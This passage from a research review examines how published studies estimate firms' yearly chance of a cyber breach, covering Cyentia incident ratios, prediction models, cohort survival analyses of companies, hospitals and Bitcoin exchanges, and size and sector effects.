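The same problem explains why the Cyentia Institute's two comparisons of firms by size in the 2025 edition differ so widely. The first uses the number of incidents relative to the number of firms. Organizations with more than $100 billion in revenue have a relative rate of 620 and those with less than $10 million have one of 0.53, so the largest firms' rate is nearly 1,200 times that of the smallest. The second uses the relative probability of at least one incident in a year, which is 3.46 for the largest firms and 0.60 for the smallest, a ratio of less than six.

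The study's first set of multiples makes sense if each is a group's share of all incidents divided by its share of all firms. The text describes them as incidents per firm, but that cannot be right. At 0.53 incidents each, the millions of small American businesses alone would have millions of incidents a year, while the public record grows by about 3,000 incidents a quarter.

Most of the gap between the two comparisons probably comes from the denominator. The first comparison uses business-register counts of firms in each revenue group, which include the vast number of small firms with no recorded incident. The second apparently uses the upper-bound model, which leaves those firms out and so makes small firms look much riskier. In the table above, the largest firms are 2.5 times as likely as the smallest to have at least one incident under the first denominator, and 64 times as likely under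 the second.

Repeat incidents further widen the gap between the average number of incidents per firm and the probability that a firm has at least one. A firm with ten incidents in a year adds ten to the incident total but only one to the number of firms affected. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) estimated that a firm with more than $100 billion in revenue had a two-in-five chance of ten or more incidents in a year. For such firms, the number of incidents can keep growing after the probability of at least one has come close to 100%.

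Neither comparison gives the hazard ratio for a first known compromise. The factor of 620 includes repeat incidents, and the factor of 3.46 describes only firms that have had an incident. Multiplying the typical 9.3% by 620 would give a probability above 100%, and multiplying a rate for all registered firms by 3.46 would greatly underestimate a large company's risk.

Estimates differ widely even for the largest firms, where the denominator hardly matters. In the 2020 edition, a chart gives their yearly chance of an incident as 89%, but the accompanying text gives it as "just over 75%". Two years later the Cyentia Institute estimated 29%, after excluding privacy-only incidents and fitting a different model. The group contains few firms, so a change in method can change the estimate a lot.

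The trend for these firms is also uncertain. In the Cyentia Institute's key findings for 2025, their yearly probability has fallen by 50% since 2008, but in the body of the study it has fallen by a third. The comparison group also changes, from firms with less than $1 billion in revenue to firms with less than $100 million. A reader can safely conclude little more than what both versions show, which is that the risk fell for the largest firms and more than doubled for smaller ones.

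### The Fortune 1000 as a near-cohort

One analysis in the 2020 edition avoids the denominator problem by including companies without an incident. The Cyentia Institute took the 2019 Fortune 1000, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest American companies by revenue, and looked up each company's incidents over the previous decade. On average, 24.5% of the companies had at least one known incident in a twelve-month period. The figure was 45.5% for the 250 largest and 10.5% for the 250 smallest.

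This is still not the rate of first compromises, but the study also reports that over 60% of the companies had at least one incident during the decade. If each company had faced an independent 24.5% chance every year, roughly 94% would have had an incident within ten years. Using a separate rate for each quarter of the list only lowers this to 86%. The actual share was far smaller, so the incidents must have been concentrated in the same companies year after year, more than size alone explains.

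If 40% of companies have no incident in ten years and the hazard is constant, that hazard is about 0.09 a year. A Fortune 1000 company with no known incident so far in the decade therefore had a yearly chance of a first one closer to 9% than to 24.5%. The 9% covers all types of incident. Its similarity to the 9.3% for a typical organization in the 2025 edition is a coincidence, because the two figures describe different firms, years and events.

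The institute chose the companies on the list at the end of the period, which makes it a weaker cohort. A company that collapsed or shrank in 2014, perhaps after a breach, is missing from the 2019 list. The list also includes companies that were small in 2010 and grew quickly, so their early years are counted as those of large companies. A list from 2009 would have avoided both problems.

### A separate model for each organization

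When a database contains many repeat incidents, an analyst can estimate an organization's incident rate from its own history. Ikegami and Kikuchi, in *Modeling the Risk of Data Breach Incidents at the Firm Level*, tried this with 16,392 data breaches at 9,358 Japanese organizations between 2005 and 2018. The records came from press reports and company announcements, and the causes listed include loss and theft as well as malware.

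Their model describes the number of days between incidents. It uses the negative binomial distribution, which gives the probability of a given number of failures before a set number of successes. Each day without an incident counts as a failure. They fitted the distribution separately to each organization. For Tokyo Electric Power, the average gap was 284 days, and the model gave a 74% chance of another incident within a year.

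Fitting a separate model to each organization requires several gaps between incidents, so Ikegami and Kikuchi could use only the 391 organizations with at least four incidents, about 4% of those in the database. Among these, the average chance of an incident within a year was 55%. To get a figure for organizations in general, they estimated how many had never reported an incident and assigned those a probability of zero, which gave an average of 11%.

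That calculation makes both of the mistakes described in the first section. It estimates risk from the organizations with the most incidents, then treats those with none as safe. It leaves out the thousands of organizations with one to three incidents. The two errors push the average in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel. The model also uses only completed gaps between incidents. If an organization had its last incident in 2012, the six years without an incident that followed are a right-censored gap, and leaving them out makes the typical wait look shorter than it was.

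Ikegami and Kikuchi also tested their predictions by holding back one gap for each organization. From the earlier gaps, they calculated the time by which the next incident had a 70% probability of happening, and they counted a prediction as correct if the incident happened by then. They were right for 214 of the 391 organizations, or 55%. They present this as a measure of accuracy, but it also checks calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated model would have been right about 70% of the time. Their model predicted incidents too soon, even for organizations with long records of them, which is unsurprising because it had as few as two gaps to learn from.

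### Predicting which firms will be breached

Other researchers use measurements of many firms to predict which ones will have an incident. Their models can score a firm that has never had one, unlike models of the time between incidents.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) forecast security incidents from 258 features of organizations' networks that an outsider can observe. These included the share of websites with untrusted security certificates and the number of the organization's addresses on daily blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning. The incidents came from three public databases and took place between August 2013 and December 2014. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. For the breached organizations, they used features from before the month of the incident.

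At a suitable threshold, the model flagged 90% of the organizations that later had a reported incident and 10% of those that did not. In one of the databases, it performed about as well when the forecast period was extended from one month to up to a year. With a threshold of 0.85, the model would have flagged four of the five largest breaches of 2014 and narrowly missed the fifth, at the retailer Target.

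Some organizations in this test are not firms. For example, hackers defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio, which was hosted by Linode, and the researchers labelled Linode's entire network as the victim. They accepted such cases because excluding them would have left too few incidents.

*RiskTeller* (Bilge, Han and Dell'Amico, 2017) predicts, months ahead, which individual computers are at risk of infection. It uses a year of records of the program files that appeared on computers at 18 enterprises. The predictions can help a security team decide which computers to check first. The paper gives no rate for firms, because 18 enterprises are too few to compare and an infection does not necessarily lead to a reported breach.

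A more recent test uses only a firm's website. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, recorded the software and services each site relied on as 1,013 features. They compared about 1,750 websites of organizations that had incidents in 2022 and 2023 with 3,971 of organizations with no known breach. Small firms often have no network of their own to scan, but nearly all have a website, so this method can cover many more of them.

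The study measures discrimination, the ability to rank breached firms above the others, by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen breached firm gets a higher score than a randomly chosen firm without a breach. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The combined model reached 0.89. A model trained on ransomware victims from 2022 and 2023 did about as well on 391 victims from the first seven months of 2024.

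Sarabi and colleagues avoid calling this a forecast because they collected the website data after the incidents, and a firm might have changed its website in response to a breach. When they repeated the analysis with archived copies of the sites from before the incidents, performance dropped. But the archive captures fewer features, and limiting the newer data to the same features caused nearly the same drop. The late collection was therefore probably not the main source of the model's accuracy.

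The choice of comparison firms is a more serious problem. The breached organizations came from incident reports and the others from a list of popular websites, so the model may partly be learning the difference between the two lists. In one of the incident databases, a model given only a firm's sector reached an AUC of 0.91, largely because that database contains so many schools and universities. Information companies were more common among the firms without a breach, which would tend to lower the score of any technology company. But the information sector ranks second highest out of twenty in the relative probabilities that the Cyentia Institute published the same year.

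### Why a good ranking is not a yearly rate

A score of 0.85 from the model of Liu, Sarabi and colleagues does not mean that a firm has an 85% chance of an incident, because the researchers trained the model on a sample in which about half of the organizations had had one. Their full data contained fewer than a thousand victims and nearly three million other organizations. A model trained on all of them would have classified every organization as safe, which is correct more than 99% of the time but useless for identifying firms at risk.

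If applied to the whole population, a model that flags 90% of 1,000 victims and 10% of 2.9 million other organizations would flag 900 victims and 290,000 organizations with no reported incident. About 0.3% of the flagged organizations would have a reported incident. That is nine times the average, so the ranking is informative, but it is far below 85%.

An analyst can correct a score for this if the true share of firms with an incident is known. A firm's odds of an incident are the odds in the population multiplied by a factor that depends on the firm's features. Moving from the training sample to the population changes only the first part, so

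p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [m/(1 − m)]

where s is the score, m is the share of breached firms in the training sample, π is their share in the population, and p is the corrected probability.

Sarabi and colleagues plot their model's scores against the observed share of breached firms, find close agreement, and take this as a sign that the model needs no further calibration. That holds for their sample, in which about 30% of the firms had an incident. For use elsewhere, the scores need the correction, which depends on π. If π is 9.3%, the figure from the 2025 edition of the Cyentia study, a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 19%. If π is 0.46%, the 2022 lower bound for firms with revenue between $10 million and $100 million, the same score becomes 1%. The website model therefore needs an average rate from another source to give a yearly rate, and the result is subject to the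 uncertainty about that rate's denominator. The formula also assumes that the firms without a breach are a fair sample of all such firms, which a list of popular websites is not.

The AUC does not detect any of this because it depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged. The Brier score is affected by such changes. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a breach, 0 for none), and a lower value is better.

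In a hypothetical population of 1,000 firms, 50 have an incident during the year. The rate is 14% among the 250 high-risk firms and 2% among the other 750. The table compares three sets of predictions.

| Prediction | High-risk firms | Other firms | AUC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plain average for every firm | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| A well-calibrated model | 14% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.045 |
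| The same model with scores from a balanced sample | 76% | 28% | 0.74 | 0.190 |

The uncorrected model ranks firms exactly as well as the calibrated one, but it predicts about 400 incidents instead of 50, and its Brier score is four times as bad as that of the plain average. Either model would work for deciding which firms to inspect first, but the plain average is better than the uncorrected scores for setting an insurance premium or a security budget. The high-risk firms in the table face seven times the risk of the others, but knowing this improves the Brier score by only about 6%, because most firms in both groups have no incident in a given year.

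None of the tests of firm-level predictions described here compared its model's score with that of the plain average. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues mention the rule that calls every organization safe, but only to explain why overall accuracy is a poor measure. Sarabi and colleagues come closer with their sector-only models, which their full model clearly beats, though again only on ranking. Ikegami and Kikuchi report the share of correct predictions in their test but don't check how a single average gap for all organizations would have performed. To make the comparison, a researcher would have to apply the model to a complete list of firms, record a probability for each, and wait a year to see which had an incident.

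## Cohort studies that followed firms until a first breach

Only a few studies start from a list of organizations and track both those that have a breach and those that never do. They cover large American companies, healthcare providers, Bitcoin exchanges and websites. Most differ from the 200-firm example either in the event they model or in how they treat firms that never experience it.

### Large American companies

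Whitman and colleagues come closest to that design. In a poster, they propose to follow the companies on the Fortune 1000 list from 2005 to 2019, with calendar time as the time scale and a recorded security incident as the event. The incidents come from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American non-profit whose database held more than 9,000 incidents. Companies with no incident stay in the analysis as right-censored observations.

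The preliminary results, based on 31 events among 500 companies, show the risk rising between 2004 and 2019. Whitman and colleagues expected the hazard to depend on industry, revenue and whether a company handles sensitive information. The difference between industries described in the first section was significant, but they caution against interpreting the hazard ratio for industry any further, because industries have no natural order. A Cox model normally gives each industry its own hazard ratio, which avoids this problem, so they may have coded industry as a single number in the preliminary model.

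The second hypothesis concerned revenue, but the results describe profit. More profitable companies had a higher risk, but the study records only successful attacks, so it can't show whether these companies attracted more attempts or defended themselves less well. Whitman and colleagues think weak defence is the less likely explanation because so much money is spent on security each year, but total spending doesn't show which companies spend it.

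The results did not support the third hypothesis. Companies that handle sensitive information had a lower estimated risk than other companies, but the difference was not significant. Whitman and colleagues suggest that such companies may face more attacks but stop most of them. Alternatively, if the model already included industry, data sensitivity could explain little more, because the typical holders of sensitive data are banks and hospitals.

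Whitman and colleagues say that full conclusions should wait until all the data have been collected, and that the Fortune list over-represents successful companies. If all 500 companies were observed for 15 years, the 31 events give a rate of about 0.43 per 100 firm-years. Allowing only for chance, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.6.

*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, by Westland, uses a larger cohort of 3,398 firms, all those on the two main American stock exchanges that filed Sarbanes-Oxley audit reports between 2005 and 2015. In these reports, management assesses the firm's internal controls and outside auditors review them separately. Westland matched the firms to a list of 388 major breaches and found 213 breaches at 184 of them. The study defines a breach broadly, and of the 388 on the list, 106 involved hacking or malware and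 103 involved a lost or stolen laptop or other portable device.

Westland's hazard model assumes that the number of days until a firm's next breach follows a normal distribution. The paper does not clearly explain how it treats the 3,214 firms with no recorded breach. It assigns each of them an average wait of 3,651 days, or ten years, but labels the regression as covering only firms with a breach. The estimates are consistent with that label, since a firm with all audit indicators at zero has an expected wait of 2,048 days, and no indicator changes that by more than 175 days. If the regression had included the unbreached firms at 3,651 days each, they would have made up 95% of the cohort, and the average wait would have been at least about 3,450 days.

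The figure of 2,048 days, or 5.6 years, therefore describes firms already known to have had a breach. It is about half the length of the eleven-year study, and that length probably explains it. Most of the 184 firms had a single breach, so the time could only be measured from the start of the study or to its end. Breaches spread evenly over eleven years fall 5.5 years after the start on average. If the true hazard were twice as high, about twice as many firms would have a breach, but the average wait among them would hardly change.

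One breach every 2,048 days is about 18 per 100 firm-years. The cohort had 184 first breaches in roughly 36,000 firm-years, or 0.5 per 100, if every firm was listed throughout. Many probably were not, judging by the number of annual reports, and the rate would then be 0.6 or 0.7. The hazard model's rate is therefore too high by a factor of 25 or more. Adding the unbreached firms at 3,651 days would have corrected only a small part of this error, because each would be counted as breached at the end of the tenth year. The average wait would then be 9.8 years, which still implies about 10 breaches per 100 firm-years.

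The paper also misinterprets its regression. The coefficient for firms whose controls the auditors found effective is minus 175 days, so these firms had shorter waits between breaches, but the paper concludes that their waits were 175 days longer, an improvement of 8.5%. The standard error is 120 days, too large to distinguish the effect from zero, and the other audit coefficients are all smaller than their standard errors. The model explains 0.66% of the variation in waiting times, but the paper reports this as around two thirds.

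Westland also concludes that a firm's size has hardly any influence on breaches. But the test compares firm sizes across types of breach, so it includes only firms that had a breach and can't show whether large firms have breaches more often than small ones.

A second model in the paper covers all 3,398 firms. It assumes that the number of breaches falls steeply with a firm's rank, and it estimates an average of 2,289 days between hacking breaches for a firm in the unbreached group. At that rate, the group's 3,214 firms would have had more than 5,000 such breaches during the study, but the list contains none. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the formula for a single firm adds up the probabilities of the whole group.

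### Healthcare organizations

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, fitted a Cox model to a much more detailed record of what each organization had bought. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, the cohort was 2,386 healthcare organizations, with data from an industry association for 2005 to 2009. Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, in which Johnson describes the work, calls them all hospitals, but the model has a separate covariate for hospitals, so the cohort must include other providers.

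The event is a security failure, whether an outsider or an insider caused it. An organization's investment is proactive if made before any failure and reactive if made in response to one. To measure the effect of reactive investment, the study must keep following at least some organizations after their first failure, so its hazard is not strictly that of a first known compromise.

The main analysis counts the security products each organization used. An appendix repeats the analysis with an estimate of the products' cost, and the results are consistent. The table gives the hazard ratios from the appendix, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

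| Covariate | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proactive investment, per unit | 0.960 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Reactive investment, per unit | 0.998 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Number of beds, per unit | 4.8 | 3.2 to 7.2 |
| Academic institution | 2.2 | 0.98 to 5.0 |

Each unit of proactive investment is associated with a hazard about 4% lower, while reactive investment shows no clear association. The coefficient printed for reactive investment is positive, which would make the hazard ratio 1.002, but the difference is trivial. The evidence that proactive investment works better than reactive investment is weaker than the evidence that proactive investment is associated with a lower hazard. If the two estimates are independent, their coefficients are about 1.7 standard errors apart, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

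The investment ratios in the table apply to organizations not under the legal pressure that Kwon and Johnson also studied. For organizations under that pressure, the ratio for proactive investment rises to about 0.99, so the association almost disappears.

A second version of the model includes a yes-or-no indicator for proactive investors. The indicator's hazard ratio is 0.056, which taken literally means a 94% lower hazard. The model also corrects for organizations choosing their own kind of investment, and the coefficient on that correction is almost as large as the indicator's. The two terms probably overlap heavily, which makes such an extreme ratio hard to trust.

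Kwon and Johnson estimated costs by multiplying the products in use by average market prices and by the size of the organization. The prices covered three years of licences and maintenance for one user and ranged from $24 for encryption to $354.50 for intrusion detection. This estimate does not show what a hospital spent or how well it ran the products. The table of hazard ratios also gives no unit for investment, so a reader cannot work out how much the hazard falls for each extra $100,000.

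The same table lists 3,982 observations but not the number of failures, though its log-likelihood gives a rough lower limit. In a standard Cox model without covariates, each event lowers the log-likelihood by the logarithm of the number of records at risk, here at most 8.3. Covariates can only improve the fit, so the final value of about −2,780 would require at least 335 failures. If Kwon and Johnson used the standard partial likelihood, their estimates are based on ten times as many events as the poster's.

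### Bitcoin exchanges

Bitcoin exchanges are closer to a frontier AI developer in that they are often young firms that hold something very valuable for their size. They sell bitcoins for ordinary money and often hold their customers' bitcoins, which a thief who gets in can transfer irreversibly.

Moore and Christin, in *Beware the Middleman* (2013), studied 40 exchanges that had opened in the previous three years. By January 2013, nine had suffered a security breach and 18 had closed, five of them after a breach. The paper's Cox model describes the time until an exchange closes rather than the time until a breach. Each doubling of daily trading volume was associated with a 16% lower hazard of closure. A previous breach was associated with 2.4 times the hazard, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2.

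Moore and Christin used logistic regression to model whether an exchange had ever had a breach. Each doubling of trading volume multiplied the odds of a breach by 1.67, with an interval from 1.18 to 2.85. For an exchange in operation for a year, the predicted chance was 20% at 275 bitcoins a day and 70% at 5,570. They had expected this, because an exchange with more trade holds more to steal. Busy exchanges were, however, less likely to close.

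Moore and Christin's logistic model does not account for when a breach happened. They included the number of months in operation because every extra month is another chance for a breach, but the estimated odds fell by about 10% a month, although the estimate was not statistically significant. One reason may be that a breach can put an exchange out of business. Bitomat and Bitcoin7 each had a breach and closed after about four months in operation, and they may have closed so early because of the breach. A hazard model of the first breach would count only the months before it.

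Such a model would also have to account for closures. Under the Cox model, a new exchange has a 29% chance of closing within a year, so exchanges would leave observation early far more often than large companies would. These exits would not be independent of the risk of a breach, because low-volume exchanges close most often and apparently have fewer breaches. The breach model would need to include at least volume.

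The dates in the paper's list of exchanges add up to about 39 exchange-years, which gives 23 breached exchanges per 100 exchange-years. The rate of first breaches must be slightly higher, because the 39 exchange-years include time after a breach.

*Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2016) is a larger follow-up that covers 80 exchanges up to March 2015. The data were split into 547 exchange-quarters, each covering one exchange for one quarter, so that volume and breaches could change over time. The outcome was again closure. The odds that an exchange would close were 13 times as high in a quarter with a breach as in one without. Exchanges closed in 10 of the 27 exchange-quarters with a breach (37%) and in 28 of the other 520 (5%).

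The follow-up does not model what makes a breach more likely, but it reports simple correlations. The rank correlation between volume and a breach in the same quarter was only 0.06 and not significant. This does not refute the earlier finding, because breaches occurred in just 5% of quarters and the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.37 even if every breach had hit the busiest exchanges. Still, the larger data set offers little support for the idea that bigger targets have more breaches.

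It also offers little sign that two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, kept intruders out. The exchange had adopted it before the breach in 15 of 20 cases with usable records (75%). That share is close to the 78% of exchanges with known two-factor status that offered it at some point.

The paper reports 25 breached exchanges in its abstract and 26 in its introduction and full list, but a later breakdown by closure adds up to 24. Of the 26 on the list, 15 had closed and 11 were still open. One exchange, Crypto-Trade, was breached long after it closed, which may explain part of the discrepancy. A difference of one or two barely changes the rate, which is about 20 breach quarters per 100 exchange-years, including repeats.

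The definition of a breach matters more. Moore and colleagues count any loss of customers' funds through the operators' negligence or misconduct. That includes theft by the operators, confiscation by the authorities and an accident at Bitomat, which reportedly lost 17,000 bitcoins when someone restarted a server incorrectly. Under this definition, one of the nine exchanges counted as breached in the first study no longer qualified. Two others were added, one of them because its breach had since come to light. With so few breaches, such changes can easily alter a coefficient.

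In *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* (2022), Mukherjee and Moore extended the work to 822 exchanges. They again used a Cox model of closure, and found that a breach had no detectable effect on how long an exchange lasted. Only 32 exchanges (4%) had a recorded breach, compared with about a third in the previous study. Some of this drop may be real, since the later list includes hundreds of newer exchanges, but the search methods also differed. Moore and colleagues ran 370 targeted searches of a Bitcoin forum and then read news articles, whereas Mukherjee and Moore combined existing data sets. Their main source of exchanges was also founded only in December 2016, so it may have missed some that had already failed.

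### Websites with an uncertain date of infection

The studies above use the date a breach became public, or only the year or quarter. *Attributing Hacks*, by Liu and colleagues, instead uses a range of dates, with the interval likelihood described earlier.

The hacked sites came from two blacklists. One contains mainly phishing sites, which imitate banks and other businesses to steal passwords, and the other contains sites that hackers had altered to redirect visitors arriving from search engines. Liu and colleagues needed old copies of each site to see what software it ran, and a public web archive had usable copies of 34,922 sites from the first list and 14,425 from the second. They compared these with 336,671 archived copies of randomly chosen .com sites. They extracted about 159,000 features from the pages' code. On sites held back for testing, their model predicted the data considerably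 better than a Cox model with fixed coefficients.

Liu and colleagues chose the hacked sites because they had been hacked, so the sample is not strictly a cohort. To correct for this, they gave each unhacked site a weight of 200, based on a rough estimate of how common hacked sites are. The model can therefore show which features raise the hazard and when, but the absolute rate depends largely on the weight. Halving the weight would roughly double the estimated hazard for an average site. The sample also excludes the 62% of sites on the phishing list that had no usable copy in the archive.

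### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the studies. The last column is a crude rate, calculated from the counts alone.

| Study | Cohort | Event in the hazard or closure model | Recorded breaches | Firms without the event | Breaches per 100 firm-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitman and colleagues | 500 large US companies, 2004–2019 | First recorded incident | 31 | Right-censored | 0.4 |
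| Westland | 3,398 listed US firms, 2005–2015 | Next breach | 213 at 184 firms | Apparently left out | 0.5 (first breaches) |
| Kwon and Johnson | 2,386 US healthcare organizations, 2005–2009 | Security failure | Not given with the hazard ratios | Right-censored | – |
| Moore and Christin | 40 Bitcoin exchanges, 2010–2013 | Closure | 9 exchanges | Right-censored | 23 |
| Moore and colleagues | 80 Bitcoin exchanges, 2010–2015 | Closure in a given quarter | 27 breach quarters | Kept in every quarter of operation | 20 |
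| Liu and colleagues | About 49,000 hacked sites and a sample of others | Infection within an interval | About 49,000 | Right-censored, with a weight of 200 | Depends on the weight |

The high rates for Bitcoin exchanges are plausible, given that the exchanges were new and held bitcoin. The rates for large companies are harder to accept, because the Cyentia Institute's figure of 24.5% a year for the Fortune 1000 is nearly 60 times the rate on the poster, whose companies come from the same list.

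Part of the gap arises because Cyentia's figure includes repeat incidents. Counting only first incidents lowers it to the 9% a year calculated earlier, still 21 times the poster's rate. Differences in the type of incident may explain some of the rest. Whitman and colleagues describe their events as successful cyberattacks, while intrusions and ransomware made up 56% of the events in Cyentia's 2022 edition. If the same share holds for first incidents at Fortune 1000 companies, Cyentia's rate falls to about 5%, or 12 times the poster's.

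Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the databases and the difficulty of matching them to companies. Cyentia's source had more than 150,000 incidents by its 2025 edition, compared with 9,000 for Whitman and colleagues, although it also covers more years and other kinds of organization. Matching is difficult because a breach notice may name a subsidiary or a brand, and a search for the parent company's name will miss it.

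The two low rates are also hard to reconcile. Westland's list had only 388 breaches, yet it matched 5.4% of all listed firms over eleven years. The Clearinghouse database has more than 20 times as many entries, and the companies on the poster are much larger than a typical listed firm, but only 6.2% of them matched over a longer period. The preliminary analysis may well have used only part of the incident data, as the poster refers to a "condensed dataset". If so, the poster's 0.4% is better read as a minimum. Westland's rate is probably too low as well, since the list was limited to major breaches and the paper cites estimates that only 3% to 30% of breaches become public.

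None of the studies has matched the same 500 companies against both databases for the same years, which would show how much each of these factors contributes.

By comparison, the choice between valid survival models makes almost no difference to the average rate, as in the ten-firm example. With the poster's counts, the Kaplan–Meier method gives a 6.2% chance of an incident over the 15 years, which is equivalent to the pooled rate of 0.43 per 100 firm-years. A Cox model would give companies different rates, but it would still have to reproduce the same 31 events. The model matters a great deal only when it leaves out the firms without a breach, as Westland's apparently did.

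## Size, sector, security spending and strategic value as predictors

A hazard model improves on an average rate only if its covariates distinguish higher-hazard firms from lower-hazard ones. Size and sector are the easiest covariates to obtain, because company accounts and business registers record them. Few firms publish their security budgets, and there seems to be no standard measure of strategic value, meaning what a firm's assets are worth to a state or other well-resourced intruder. The four covariates are also correlated. Large firms spend more on security and tend to hold more that is worth stealing, so a study of one covariate may be measuring the effect of another.

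### Size

The cohort studies contain too few breaches to compare many kinds of firm. A case-control study avoids this problem by starting with organizations that have already been breached (the cases) and choosing a comparison group that has not (the controls). The researcher then compares how common a property is in the two groups.

Thonnard, Bilge and colleagues used this design in *Are You at Risk* to study targeted email attacks, in which the attacker picks the recipients in advance. The cases were 3,183 organizations that had received at least one such email, according to a large security company's mail-scanning service. The controls were 15,915 organizations sampled at random from the 37,213 that had received ordinary malware in 2013.

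A case-control study produces an odds ratio. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are large organizations, compared with 100 of 5,000 controls. The odds of being large are 200 to 800 among the cases and 100 to 4,900 among the controls, so the odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 12.25.

Thonnard and colleagues measured size by the number of employees who used the mail service. Each ratio in the table compares one size group with all the other organizations in the study.

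| Employees using the service | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 5,000 | 27.1 | 20.6 to 35.7 |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 14.1 | 12.5 to 17.0 |
| 251 to 1,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| 1 to 250 | 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| Unknown | 0.21 | 0.18 to 0.23 |

These ratios, like the scores of a model trained on a balanced sample, can't give a yearly probability, because the researchers chose how many controls to include. In the invented example, doubling the controls would lower the share of large organizations that are cases from 67% to 50% but leave the odds ratio at 12.25. Thonnard and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a proper test of prediction would need a full cohort study.

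Lee (2012) reports in *Who's Next* that 2% of customers of Symantec's mail-scanning service received at least one targeted attack in 2011. The share was 1.1% among customers with up to 250 users and 69% among those with more than 5,000.

The probability for large customers is 61 times that for small ones. The odds ratio is 195, and the hazard ratio is 103 if the hazard was constant through the year. These three ratios differ widely because the event was so common among large customers. An analyst who multiplied the hazard for small customers by the odds ratio would get nearly twice the correct hazard for large customers.

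Much of the difference may come from the number of mailboxes. If small customers had 50 users on average, and every user faced the same risk, a customer with 5,000 users would have a 68% chance of at least one targeted email, almost exactly what Lee observed. In that case, size would measure the number of ways into a firm and be a poor indicator of how much attackers want what it has.

Neither study measures compromise. The attacks in the case-control study failed at the first step because the mail service blocked them. The hazard of compromise is roughly the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a large firm faces 100 times as many attempts as a small one, but each is a twentieth as likely to succeed, its hazard is only five times as high.

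Studies of recorded incidents find a higher risk at larger firms. Caro Rincon and Ordóñez (2023), in *The impact of cyber security management practices*, fitted a logistic model to monthly data on 2,571 listed companies from 2015 to 2023 and found a positive, statistically significant coefficient for size. Tilburg University's *Why some companies are more likely to fall victim to cyberattacks* (2026), a notice about Tal Strauss's doctoral research on American public companies, also reports a higher risk at larger companies, and a lower risk at more profitable ones. Whitman and colleagues found a higher risk at more profitable companies, but from only 31 events.

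Thonnard and colleagues also followed their organizations through the first quarter of 2014. Attackers targeted 1 in 1.4 of the largest organizations and 1 in 8.2 of the smallest, which fits the earlier odds ratios, but this sample still included the organizations attacked in 2013. Among organizations that had been controls, the rate of new targeting was 1 in 16.8 for the largest and 1 in 12.8 for the smallest. Thonnard and colleagues treat the figure for the largest as an outlier and suggest that attackers may have turned to smaller organizations. Another explanation is that attackers had already targeted most of the large organizations they cared about in 2013, so the large ones left among the controls interested them less. The comparison is tentative because the paper doesn't make the denominator of this rate clear. The comparison is relevant here because a model of first known compromises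 also describes only the firms that have not yet had one.

The main difficulty in applying a size coefficient to a new firm is that it combines several things, including the number of ways an attacker can get in, the firm's visibility, the value of what it holds and the chance that a compromise becomes public. These rise together in most corporations, so the coefficient will probably underestimate the hazard for a company with 500 employees and one extremely valuable secret. Bitcoin exchanges, for example, had high breach rates although many were young firms.

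### Sector

Thonnard and colleagues calculated odds ratios for sectors in the same way. The table shows a selection.

| Sector | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National security and international affairs | 22.6 | 4.9 to 55.6 |
| Railroad transportation | 11.3 | 1.3 to 44.9 |
| Metal mining | 4.1 | 1.7 to 9.9 |
| Chemicals | 2.9 | 2.1 to 4.0 |
| Banks and other deposit-takers | 2.7 | 2.0 to 3.8 |
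| Communications | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Legal services | 0.58 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| Agricultural services | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.75 |

Of the 78 sectors in the data, 37 were significantly more common among the cases and eight were significantly less common. Chance alone would produce about four significant results, so most of these associations are probably real. The ranking of the top sectors is much less certain because the intervals for national security and railroads are very wide.

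The ratios for sector and size come from separate calculations. Railroad companies tend to be large, so part of their high ratio may be due to size. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, included both sector and size in one regression, using an official survey of Israeli firms. In the preferred model, high revenue raised the chance that a firm had handled an attack in the past 12 months by 23 percentage points. Being in a high-risk industry, such as manufacturing or information and communication, raised it by 14 points, and being a high-tech firm raised it by 11. Sector therefore seems to matter even among firms of similar size.

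A sector code can still be too broad to help. Business services was among the sectors that attackers targeted most often in absolute numbers, but Thonnard and colleagues found no significantly higher odds for it. Their classification puts software companies in business services, alongside advertising agencies and cleaning contractors, so the result is of little use for a company that develops AI models. *Cyber Risk Structure*, a report by the security vendor Trend Micro, also finds that organizations in the same industry differ substantially in the attacks they face and in how exposed they are.

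A sector coefficient also reflects the sector's usual level of security. *The Drivers of Cyber Risk* finds that financial firms face more attacks than other firms but have lower average costs, which it attributes to their greater investment in IT security. The coefficient for banks is reasonable for a new bank with typical bank security, but a payments start-up that faces the same attackers with a small security team probably has a higher hazard than that coefficient implies.

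### Why security spending can look harmful

Security spending should make a firm harder to compromise, but simple comparisons often link it to more compromises. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, shows how this can happen with spending and even with installing software updates. When studies account for a firm's exposure and the threat it faces, better security helps explain lower rates of compromise, especially when the studies measure security in several ways.

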